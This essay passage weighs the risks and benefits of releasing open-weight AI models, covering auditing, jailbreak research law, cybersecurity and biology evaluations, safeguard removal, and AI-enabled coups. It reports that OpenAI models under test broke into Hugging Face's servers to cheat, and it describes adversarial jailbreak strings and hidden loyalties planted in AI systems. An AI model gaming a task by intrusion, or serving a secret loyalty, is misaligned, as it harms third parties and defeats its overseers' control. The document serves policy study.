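Other faults are easier to find by querying the model. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited networks that make clinical predictions. Without access to the model files, it sent the networks test cases, measured how their outputs departed from a reference it had chosen, and wrote up the results. A hospital could check a supplier's product this way without the supplier revealing its weights. However, the auditing model reported random noise as faithfully as the faults the researchers had planted, so somebody still had to judge which findings mattered. A clinical prediction network is also much easier to test thoroughly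 than a language model, which accepts any text.

Researchers can study bias, error rates and weak safeguards fairly well without access to a model's weights. They have even used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that further training can weaken a model's refusals. But they need the weights, or something close to them, to trace how a behaviour arises, to search for a trigger nobody has guessed, or to repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

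Work on open models can also expose faults in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of apparent gibberish that made those models answer questions they were trained to refuse. The same strings often worked on hosted models from OpenAI and Google, whose weights the team did not have. The companies learned of a weakness they could try to fix, but anyone with the open weights could have computed the same attack.

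### Access by invitation

Structured access can let auditors see inside a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers) from white-box access, which adds the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. Auditors may also need the training data, the source code and the company's own test results. Someone who downloads K3 gets none of the training data, so an auditor with this kind of access to a closed model could learn more than an outsider with an open-weight one.

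Auditors still rarely get more than black-box access, and whether they do depends on the developer's goodwill, according to the same report, and Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that limited access makes such assessments less rigorous. It proposes three levels of access and suggests considering the deepest for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, or when the release decision depends on the results.

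Open weights let people investigate a model without an invitation from the company that made it. Invited auditors are less good at finding problems that nobody thought to ask about, and a company can decline to invite its critics back. But for a question such as whether a model could help make a weapon, a few expert auditors with deep access are probably more useful than thousands of people with the weights.

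### The exemption that researchers did not get

Researchers can also test a hosted model as ordinary customers, but the provider may close their accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) collects several examples. Midjourney twice banned Reid Southen, who had reported that its image generator reproduced other people's work. He opened two more accounts to finish the study, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Another team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated attempts to bypass its safeguards led to suspension.

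In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in AI models from section 1201, which bans breaking digital locks. Security groups and academics wanted the exemption to also cover research on other harmful outputs, and the Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research. Trade groups for app developers and for film and music companies objected that the proposal was too broad or premature.

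Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024. An exemption requires proof that section 1201 is what stands in the way, and she concluded that it wasn't:

- A banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, which doesn't break a lock.
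- Waiting between requests to stay under a usage limit is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- A model handles a jailbreak prompt much like any other prompt, so the researcher has not disabled anything.

She thought the real obstacles were the companies' terms of service and their control of the machines, and she had no power over either. She also worried that an exemption would imply that people without one were breaking the law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these decisions, supported an exemption. It agreed with most of her analysis but thought a researcher might break section 1201 by using a jailbreak prompt to extract the hidden instructions a company gives its model.

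HackerOne, a security company that had backed the petition, titled its response to the decision *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that researchers threatened with legal action over these techniques can now cite the Office's reasoning. They still have no formal protection. Breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal, and some methods may violate a separate federal anti-hacking law.

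Midjourney could still have closed an account even under a full exemption. One study in the record found that independent testers had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because they could run them locally without risking a ban. This is good evidence that open weights attract outside scrutiny, but it also means the closed models people use most may get less of it.

### What "many eyes" achieved in software

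The letter's signatories compare open weights to open source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The programmer Eric S. Raymond made the classic version of this claim in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly notice almost any problem and somebody will know how to fix it. Two famous cases show how much the claim depends on having enough of these people.

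Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could send a server a short message labelled as much longer. Because OpenSSL didn't check the length, the server would send back up to 64 kilobytes of other data from its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012. Although anyone could read it, nobody reported the problem until April 2014, when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large companies that relied on the program began to fund it only after the discovery.

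**The xz backdoor** was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the tired volunteer who maintained xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems, and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions that could let the holder of a secret key take over certain machines. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was missing from the public code repository, so someone reading the source there would not have seen the attack work. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

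Openness helped an impostor take over xz, but it also let Andres Freund, an outsider to the project, take the program apart and expose the impostor without needing anyone's permission. It was luck that someone with Freund's skills was measuring login times that month, and policymakers cannot rely on such luck.

The comparison with AI models is weaker than the signatories suggest. Jia Tan hid the attack in files that people don't read, and a weights file consists entirely of numbers that people can't interpret. A few lines of code fixed Heartbleed, whereas fixing a fault in a model may require more training, which can introduce new faults. AI tools are making software easier to check because they can now read millions of lines of code, but they haven't yet made weights easier to check.

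### When equal tools favour the defender

A week before the letter, a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face became the best-known example for the defenders' argument. OpenAI had been testing some of its models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The models gained internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its servers to cheat, partly with stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws.

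Hugging Face had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. It first sent the log to hosted models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside the company. Similarly, Sacks said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

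Hugging Face's experience shows that a provider's filters can hinder a defender during an attack. The company's business is built on open models, but it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. A provider could solve much of the problem by verifying security teams and loosening the filters for them, as Anthropic now does for some public-sector customers. However, a company would need to get approval before an attack and would still have to send its secrets to the provider.

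Even when attackers have the same model, defenders have an advantage with unreleased software, because only the developer can search it. Flaws that AI finds at that stage can be fixed before attackers see them. Defenders who have the source code can also search it more easily than attackers who have only the finished program.

After someone finds a flaw in software already in use, somebody has to write, test and release a fix, and then every user has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed and locate the flaw. Releasing the fix therefore starts a race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the fix, as these invented figures illustrate.

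| Situation | Attackers build an attack from the fix in | Users install the fix in | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides work by hand | 40 days | 30 days | 0 |
| AI speeds up the attackers | 2 days | 30 days | 28 |
| Users also update automatically | 2 days | 1 day | 0 |

In the second row, defenders may have the same AI as the attackers and still be worse off, because the delay comes from installing the fix. Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet after Heartbleed and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers. About 318,000 were still vulnerable a month later and 309,000 after two months, so few of the owners who missed the first month acted in the second. Phones and web browsers would be fixed much faster because they update themselves, while hospital scanners and factory controllers would often take longer than the servers did.

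Equal access therefore helps most where defenders can patch quickly. When patching takes longer, a head start helps defenders more than equal access does. With Mythos, Anthropic gave selected companies such a head start, which lasts until an open-weight model catches up. The case for open release is strongest for abilities that attackers already have, because release then mainly increases the number of defenders who have them.

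Biology is the hardest case for the signatories, who discuss defence only against cyberattacks. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if all went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the trials took most of that year, and many people in poorer countries waited until 2022 for a dose. Giving defenders a better model would mainly speed up the design, which was already fast. How much a model would help an attacker is a separate question, but if the help is substantial, the attacker would have the advantage even when both sides have the same model.

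### Single points of failure

The signatories also object that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". The suspension of Fable 5 in June was a clear example. That month's executive order set up early government access to the most capable models, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the order defines them by a classified threshold. A business therefore can't check in advance whether the order covers the model it depends on.

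Open products can be single points of failure too, as OpenSSL was when one developer maintained code used by half a million websites. If thousands of hospitals ran their own copies of K3, a jailbreak that worked on one copy would probably work on the rest. Companies also build products on other companies' models, as Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and a backdoor in a popular model could pass into those products. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 for everyone at once, but each owner of a separate copy of an open model would have to hear about a problem and fix it, and judging by Graham's figures, many would not.

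Having several models that different developers trained independently protects against shared faults, whether the models are open or closed. Open release adds to that variety when it keeps more developers in business, but adds little when everyone adapts the same two or three models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also gives a political reason for variety, which is that a handful of closed providers might gain enough influence over regulators to keep newcomers out.

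Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for security on the day of Amodei's reply, but it accepts that the world needs both open and closed models. An organization could rent a closed model for daily work and keep an open-weight one ready as a backup. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing the backup before an emergency. A hospital could run a small model on its existing server. This model would summarize referral letters less well than K3, but it would still be available if a provider or a government turned off the better model.

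## The argument that open release cannot be undone and helps attackers

A hospital can rely on a downloaded backup model because no provider or government can take it back. A criminal who downloads the same weights can rely on them for the same reason. The main argument against releasing powerful models starts from that fact:

1. The model gives real help with serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon.
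2. Safeguards do not bind someone who holds the weights.
3. The developer cannot monitor what that person does.
4. Nobody can reverse the release.
5. Therefore open release gives attackers lasting help that the developer could have limited by hosting the model.

### How far the premises hold

There is little dispute about safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that people can remove them from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

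A person who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with anyone else. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies that specialize in hosting these models know which ones they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. This matters for a model as large as Kimi K3, because few criminals own the eight top Nvidia chips needed to run it. It doesn't help with models that fit on a laptop or hosts that choose not to monitor.

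Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release has no "undo" function, because people can go on using and sharing their copies whatever the developer does. Download sites can remove a file, but that stops only new downloads from those sites. The developer also cannot make anyone install a version that fixes a flaw, and a malicious user who depends on the flaw has a reason to avoid that version.

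These facts about safeguards, monitoring and recall apply to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, that the model gives real help with serious harm.

Seger and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had clearly reached that point, but they expected some models to reach it soon and recommended that developers not release those, "at least not initially". They accepted that open source had done much more good than harm in ordinary software, where publishing code helps defenders more than attackers. They expected releasing highly capable models to help attackers more, partly because researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's weaknesses and often have no simple fix for them. To keep some of the benefits of openness, they suggested releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors structured access, and letting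 the public take part in decisions about AI.

The word "initially" matters because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a released one. Spending three months testing a model that turns out to be safe delays its benefits by three months, whereas no later test can undo the release of a dangerous model. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain and a test could settle it. Alone, it could also justify waiting forever, since no test proves that a model is safe, so developers also need a standard for when the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify waiting.

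### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed such a standard, a framework for estimating marginal risk, which is the harm that open release adds to what was already possible. They applied it to one cyber example, the use of models to find flaws in software. They discussed biology only briefly, but the same steps apply. The table shows both examples as they stood in early 2024.

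| Step | Finding flaws in software | Helping a novice make a known pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have | Lone hackers, small groups or states search programs for flaws they can exploit | Someone without expert training looks for guidance |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Much of the information is on the internet |
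| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies search their own code, reward outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection | Governments restrict access to pathogens, many DNA suppliers screen orders, and laboratory work is difficult |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Two studies found no significant advantage over internet access |
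| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk | Fairly easily, since they can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | With difficulty, since vaccines and treatments take a long time |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and pay to use them | Lack of information is not the main obstacle |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with editing software, but now anyone could use an open image model that someone else had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Such images had already caused harm in several known cases, and some of the models ran on an ordinary phone.

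Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out steps. The study of biological risk, for example, did not establish how much open models added to what people could already find. They say an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

The papers by Kapoor and colleagues and by Seger and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence about models that existed in early 2024, and said the risk would change as models and defences changed. Seger and colleagues were writing about models that did not exist yet. The framework's inventors also acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The second limit is a bigger problem for open models than for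 closed ones, because a provider that discovers a new danger can still change a hosted model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI supplied some of the missing evidence when it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could turn a model into. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to modify gpt-oss as an attacker would, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

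The researchers imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests. They then used OpenAI's training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They kept all the versions private and compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

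In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1.

The hacking version hardly improved after Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice puzzles. It still did worse than o3, and no model could break through the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker might tolerate that many attempts when searching a program on a private computer, but not when trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

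According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered versions stayed below OpenAI's "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The company also found that on most of its biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss.

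OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But the comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative ability, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training. Their estimate of gpt-oss's absolute ability is less secure, because their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and their tools were simple. A real attacker might have got more out of the model.

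The result is also weak evidence about later models. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI began to treat its closed, hosted ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, a threshold that gpt-oss did not reach. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach it if progress continued.

### What governments found in 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed most since 2024. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model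 at hacking, reached step 11.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if somebody gives it a way in and tells it to attack. The simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the intruder, so a well-defended company would be a much harder target.

K3 did worse on a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. However, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

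These comparisons understate what K3 adds, because the agencies switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a request depends heavily on how the request is worded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating such a purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on its hacking and biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. An attacker may find a slightly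 weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

Price matters too, because attackers can make many attempts. AISI calculated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In biology, UK AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting lab work. That weakens the table's assumption that lack of information is not the main obstacle, because troubleshooting is a practical skill that novices could not easily learn from a search engine. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence about safeguards, not about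 how much the model would help a novice.

The 2024 conclusion that the evidence was weak was therefore reasonable at the time, but it is now out of date for hacking. It is probably out of date for biology too, though the evidence for that comes from tests of knowledge and advice. A stronger test would compare how well novices do real but harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

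The argument would be much weaker if developers could release models that had never learned the dangerous material. An attacker could still remove such a model's refusals, but would get little dangerous information from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these to need a second look.
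2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those that seemed to contain dangerous knowledge.

The researchers trained some models on the text left after both stages of filtering. They trained others under a stricter rule, using only text that had passed the first stage, and compared both groups with a model trained on all the text. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects.

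O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning also did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly weakened the other safeguards in the comparison. This helps honest users, such as a hospital that teaches a model its own abbreviations and could otherwise weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

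An important weakness of filtering is that models can still make good use of information supplied with a question, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but none of their defences survived a combination of attacks. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is true of a simple fact, but it is less convincing if the model mainly helps by combining many scattered papers into a plan.

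The attack's 300 million tokens were also only about one-twentieth of 1% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. A government could afford much more training and would have its own biologists, so filtering is more useful against people who lack that money and expertise.

### Removable modules

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this that researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small separate group of parameters, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, the virology module learns from all of it and the shared parameters learn from only part of it, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module.

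A developer could keep the module in a hosted version for approved laboratories and delete it from the published weights. With four sensitive subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions, which would take 16 separate runs to produce by filtering.

Roland and colleagues tried this on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size, and both methods worked better as the models grew. Modules did much better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions. After filtering, the models could then predict text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model could after 85% of its training, compared with 60% after deleting a module. Even 60% is far from zero because a model needs only general English to predict much of any scientific paper.

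Their attack on the finished models used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's. K3 is also 560 times larger than the biggest model they tested. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. In his July reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei nevertheless called this research a promising way to make open-weight models safer (Anthropic).

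Some dangerous skills are harder to deal with because they overlap with useful ones. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Moonshot ran into this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, when it removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice environments but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, below the 90.5% of a similar version without these measures but above the previous Kimi's score.

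Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since closed models set that frontier, the rule lets Moonshot publish anything slightly behind them. The rule does limit Moonshot, which apparently gave something up to follow it, but attackers still got a better open-weight model than they had before.

OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some biology data from training may achieve little. The company filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more from the training data of a much smaller model and found a clear effect.

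### Closed models are misused and can be stolen

Attackers can still use a model when its developer hosts it. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that skilled attackers could still break safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got Claude to help by lying about the purpose of the work.

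Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could also use what it learned to improve its detection, as it later did with the new filter for Fable 5. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have seen the campaign, though each victim might still have detected the intrusion on its own.

Counts of known misuse will tend to make closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are, because providers of hosted models watch for misuse and publish reports about it, while misuse of a downloaded model usually comes to light only if someone investigates the attack or the attackers reveal it. In 2024, for example, Reuters found published papers in which researchers linked to China's army described building a military tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

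Closed weights can also be leaked or stolen. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately. A skilled intelligence service might steal a frontier model without anyone finding out.

The possibility of theft weakens the case for closed models mainly when the feared attacker is a state. A state that steals a model gets everything an open release would have given it, but it will probably keep the weights to itself, so ordinary criminals gain nothing. A closed model with poor security therefore offers little protection against a hostile government, but it can still keep a dangerous ability from thousands of less capable people.

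### When a similar model is already public

The marginal-risk argument, in its simplest form, is that someone who can already download K3 gains little from a second model of the same ability. OpenAI relied on this argument for gpt-oss. It is sound for a single release, but it can mislead when every developer uses it in turn.

Suppose a test measures models' dangerous ability, and everyone agrees that a model scoring 80 would be too dangerous to release. The best open-weight model scores 60. A developer releases one that scores 64 and says, correctly, that it adds only 4 points. The next developer compares its model with that one and releases at 68. After five such releases, the best open-weight model scores 80, although each release added only 4 points.

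Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. In the example, the fifth developer would have to stop at 80, however close its rivals were. But the limit works only if every developer able to reach 80 points follows it. If one publishes anyway, the others protect nobody by holding back similar models, and their users lose the benefits. A developer deciding alone therefore has to guess what its competitors, possibly in another country, will do.

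### How much time a lag buys

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by several months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". On this view, dangerous abilities will spread eventually, so society should use the time between their first appearance and general availability to prepare.

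How much time defenders need before open-weight models arrive depends on what they have to do. If they need D months to prepare and the models arrive after L months, people are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. D and L are hypothetical here.

| Ability | Defenders need | Exposed with a 4-month lag | Exposed with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a browser that updates itself | 1 month | 0 months | 0 months |
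| Finding flaws in hospital equipment | 18 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Helping a novice start a pandemic | 60 months | 56 months | 48 months |

For the browser, the shorter lag is enough, and withholding the model for longer would only deprive people of it. For hospital equipment, eight more months remove more than half of the exposure. For a pandemic, people would still be exposed for four years despite the extra eight months, but those months could be worth more than in the other cases because each one carries the risk of a far greater disaster.

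A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous over time, as companies use it, or a better one, to repair their programs. An attacker with a 2026 model will find less to exploit in well-maintained software in 2029. Instructions for making a pathogen do not become less dangerous in this way. Better vaccines, air filtration and disease monitoring could reduce the danger, but they would need years of public spending and may never remove it. The fact that a released model cannot be recalled is therefore a much more serious objection in biology than in cybersecurity, where the worst of the danger may pass.

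AISI's measurements give defenders reason not to rely on a fixed lag between closed and open-weight models. The lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and 2026, and the two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen. A six-month lag protects defenders less if the open-weight models that follow are much more capable. Defenders also need to know when the lag has begun. If a company keeps a new model secret, or governments do not test it, defenders may learn of the danger only when a comparable open-weight model appears.

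Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* bases the case for open release on combining this kind of preparation with technical safeguards and new standards. That seems right for hacking at the level of K3, because similar models are already public, many defenders can use them, and filtering can slow the next advance a little. It seems wrong for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, since no lag yet measured would give society enough time to prepare. The case for withholding that ability would remain strong until the defences existed, even if building them took years.

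## Whether exclusive control of very powerful AI could let a few people take power

If a developer withholds a dangerous model from the public, its own executives and engineers can still use it, and so can any government that gets early access. Some researchers fear that a powerful enough model would let such a group take over a country.

A coup, in which a small group illegally takes control of the state, is a different worry from market power. A hospital that pays too much for a model can look for another supplier or complain to a competition regulator. After a coup, the regulator would answer to the group that took power.

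Until now, anyone who wanted to rule has needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, the judges said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

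The fullest argument that AI could remove this check is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots as well as computers. This AI did not exist when they wrote, but they thought AI companies could probably afford to run millions of copies of it by 2030. They think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

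### Robots and officials that obey one person

A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot's developer decides in training whose orders the robot follows and what it does when orders conflict.

The Forethought researchers imagine a country that replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis. The head of state is formally the commander-in-chief and wants the robots to obey him. The robots' developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. If he later orders them to surround parliament, some may obey.

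Militaries would have good reason to prevent this, but war or fear of falling behind a rival could rush them. Better rules are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, judges and ministers may disagree about which orders are legal, and a robot that stopped whenever the law was unclear would be of little use in a war. A leader could also use an AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept.

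Plotters would not need to control the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups succeeded because nobody with more soldiers intervened. A few years before the Dahomey coup, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, but French troops restored him within days. The danger therefore depends more on whether anyone else is able and willing to stop the plotters than on how many robots obey them.

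A ruler could also replace civil servants with AI. Officials who object to an order to prosecute the opposition can resign, leak it or delay carrying it out, but AI systems trained to follow the ruler's instructions would do none of these. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

### Hidden loyalties

A president who openly demanded robots loyal only to himself would meet resistance. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would avoid that resistance, because it would appear to serve its owner until the person it was secretly loyal to gave it an order.

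Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the chief executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to use AI to seize power. Suppose that AI systems have replaced most of the company's researchers and do whatever the chief executive asks. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps design its successor and makes it loyal to him too. A few generations later, defence contractors use the company's AI to design weapons. The army may test the weapons carefully when it buys them, but by then the company's AI systems have been secretly loyal to the chief executive for years.

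In 2025 the Forethought researchers thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in an AI system unnoticed, because that would take a lot of technical work by people who might talk. They thought it would be much easier once AI did the work. They also expected detection methods to improve, though experiments on finding planted loyalties and backdoors have had mixed results so far. A loyalty that survives several generations of models and then directs a coup would go far beyond anything in those experiments, and the researchers support that possibility by reasoning alone.

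### Models that stay inside the lab

Developers use new models themselves before they sell them. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but did not release it until June. Employees may also have versions with few safeguards. When Forethought published its report, nothing required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

A few months of private use matter little if hundreds of employees have the same access and can see what their bosses do with it. But the researchers expect companies to restrict models to fewer staff as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive or a president could still demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or national security. If AI also takes over the research, they expect that most staff will no longer need access.

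Control of the chips adds to the inequality. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% when it had more computing power to work on the problems. An executive who decides how a company uses its chips can therefore get much better results from a model than an employee using the same one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several things that a small group might do with such an advantage:

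- **Hack the army.** If one company's AI has designed most of the military's robots, they may share flaws that let an attacker disable some and take over others.
- **Build a private force.** Automated factories could produce armed drones without workers who might report it.
- **Win by ordinary politics.** AI advisers could plan campaigns, find legal loopholes and help a head of state weaken the courts and legislature step by step.

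The private force seems the least plausible, since factories need land, electricity and suppliers, and people would notice them. Hacking looks closer than it did in April 2025, because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. But hacking could bring down a government only if the army relied heavily on autonomous weapons. Political advice wouldn't require robots, though the researchers admit they don't know how far AI could surpass human politicians.

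They also expected fewer companies to stay at the frontier, partly because the cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year. But the computing needed to match a given model was falling threefold a year, which helps others catch up. In late 2026 several companies still compete at the frontier, and open-weight models follow within months. The concentration of power inside a company is much harder for outsiders to measure.

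### Amodei on governments and AI companies

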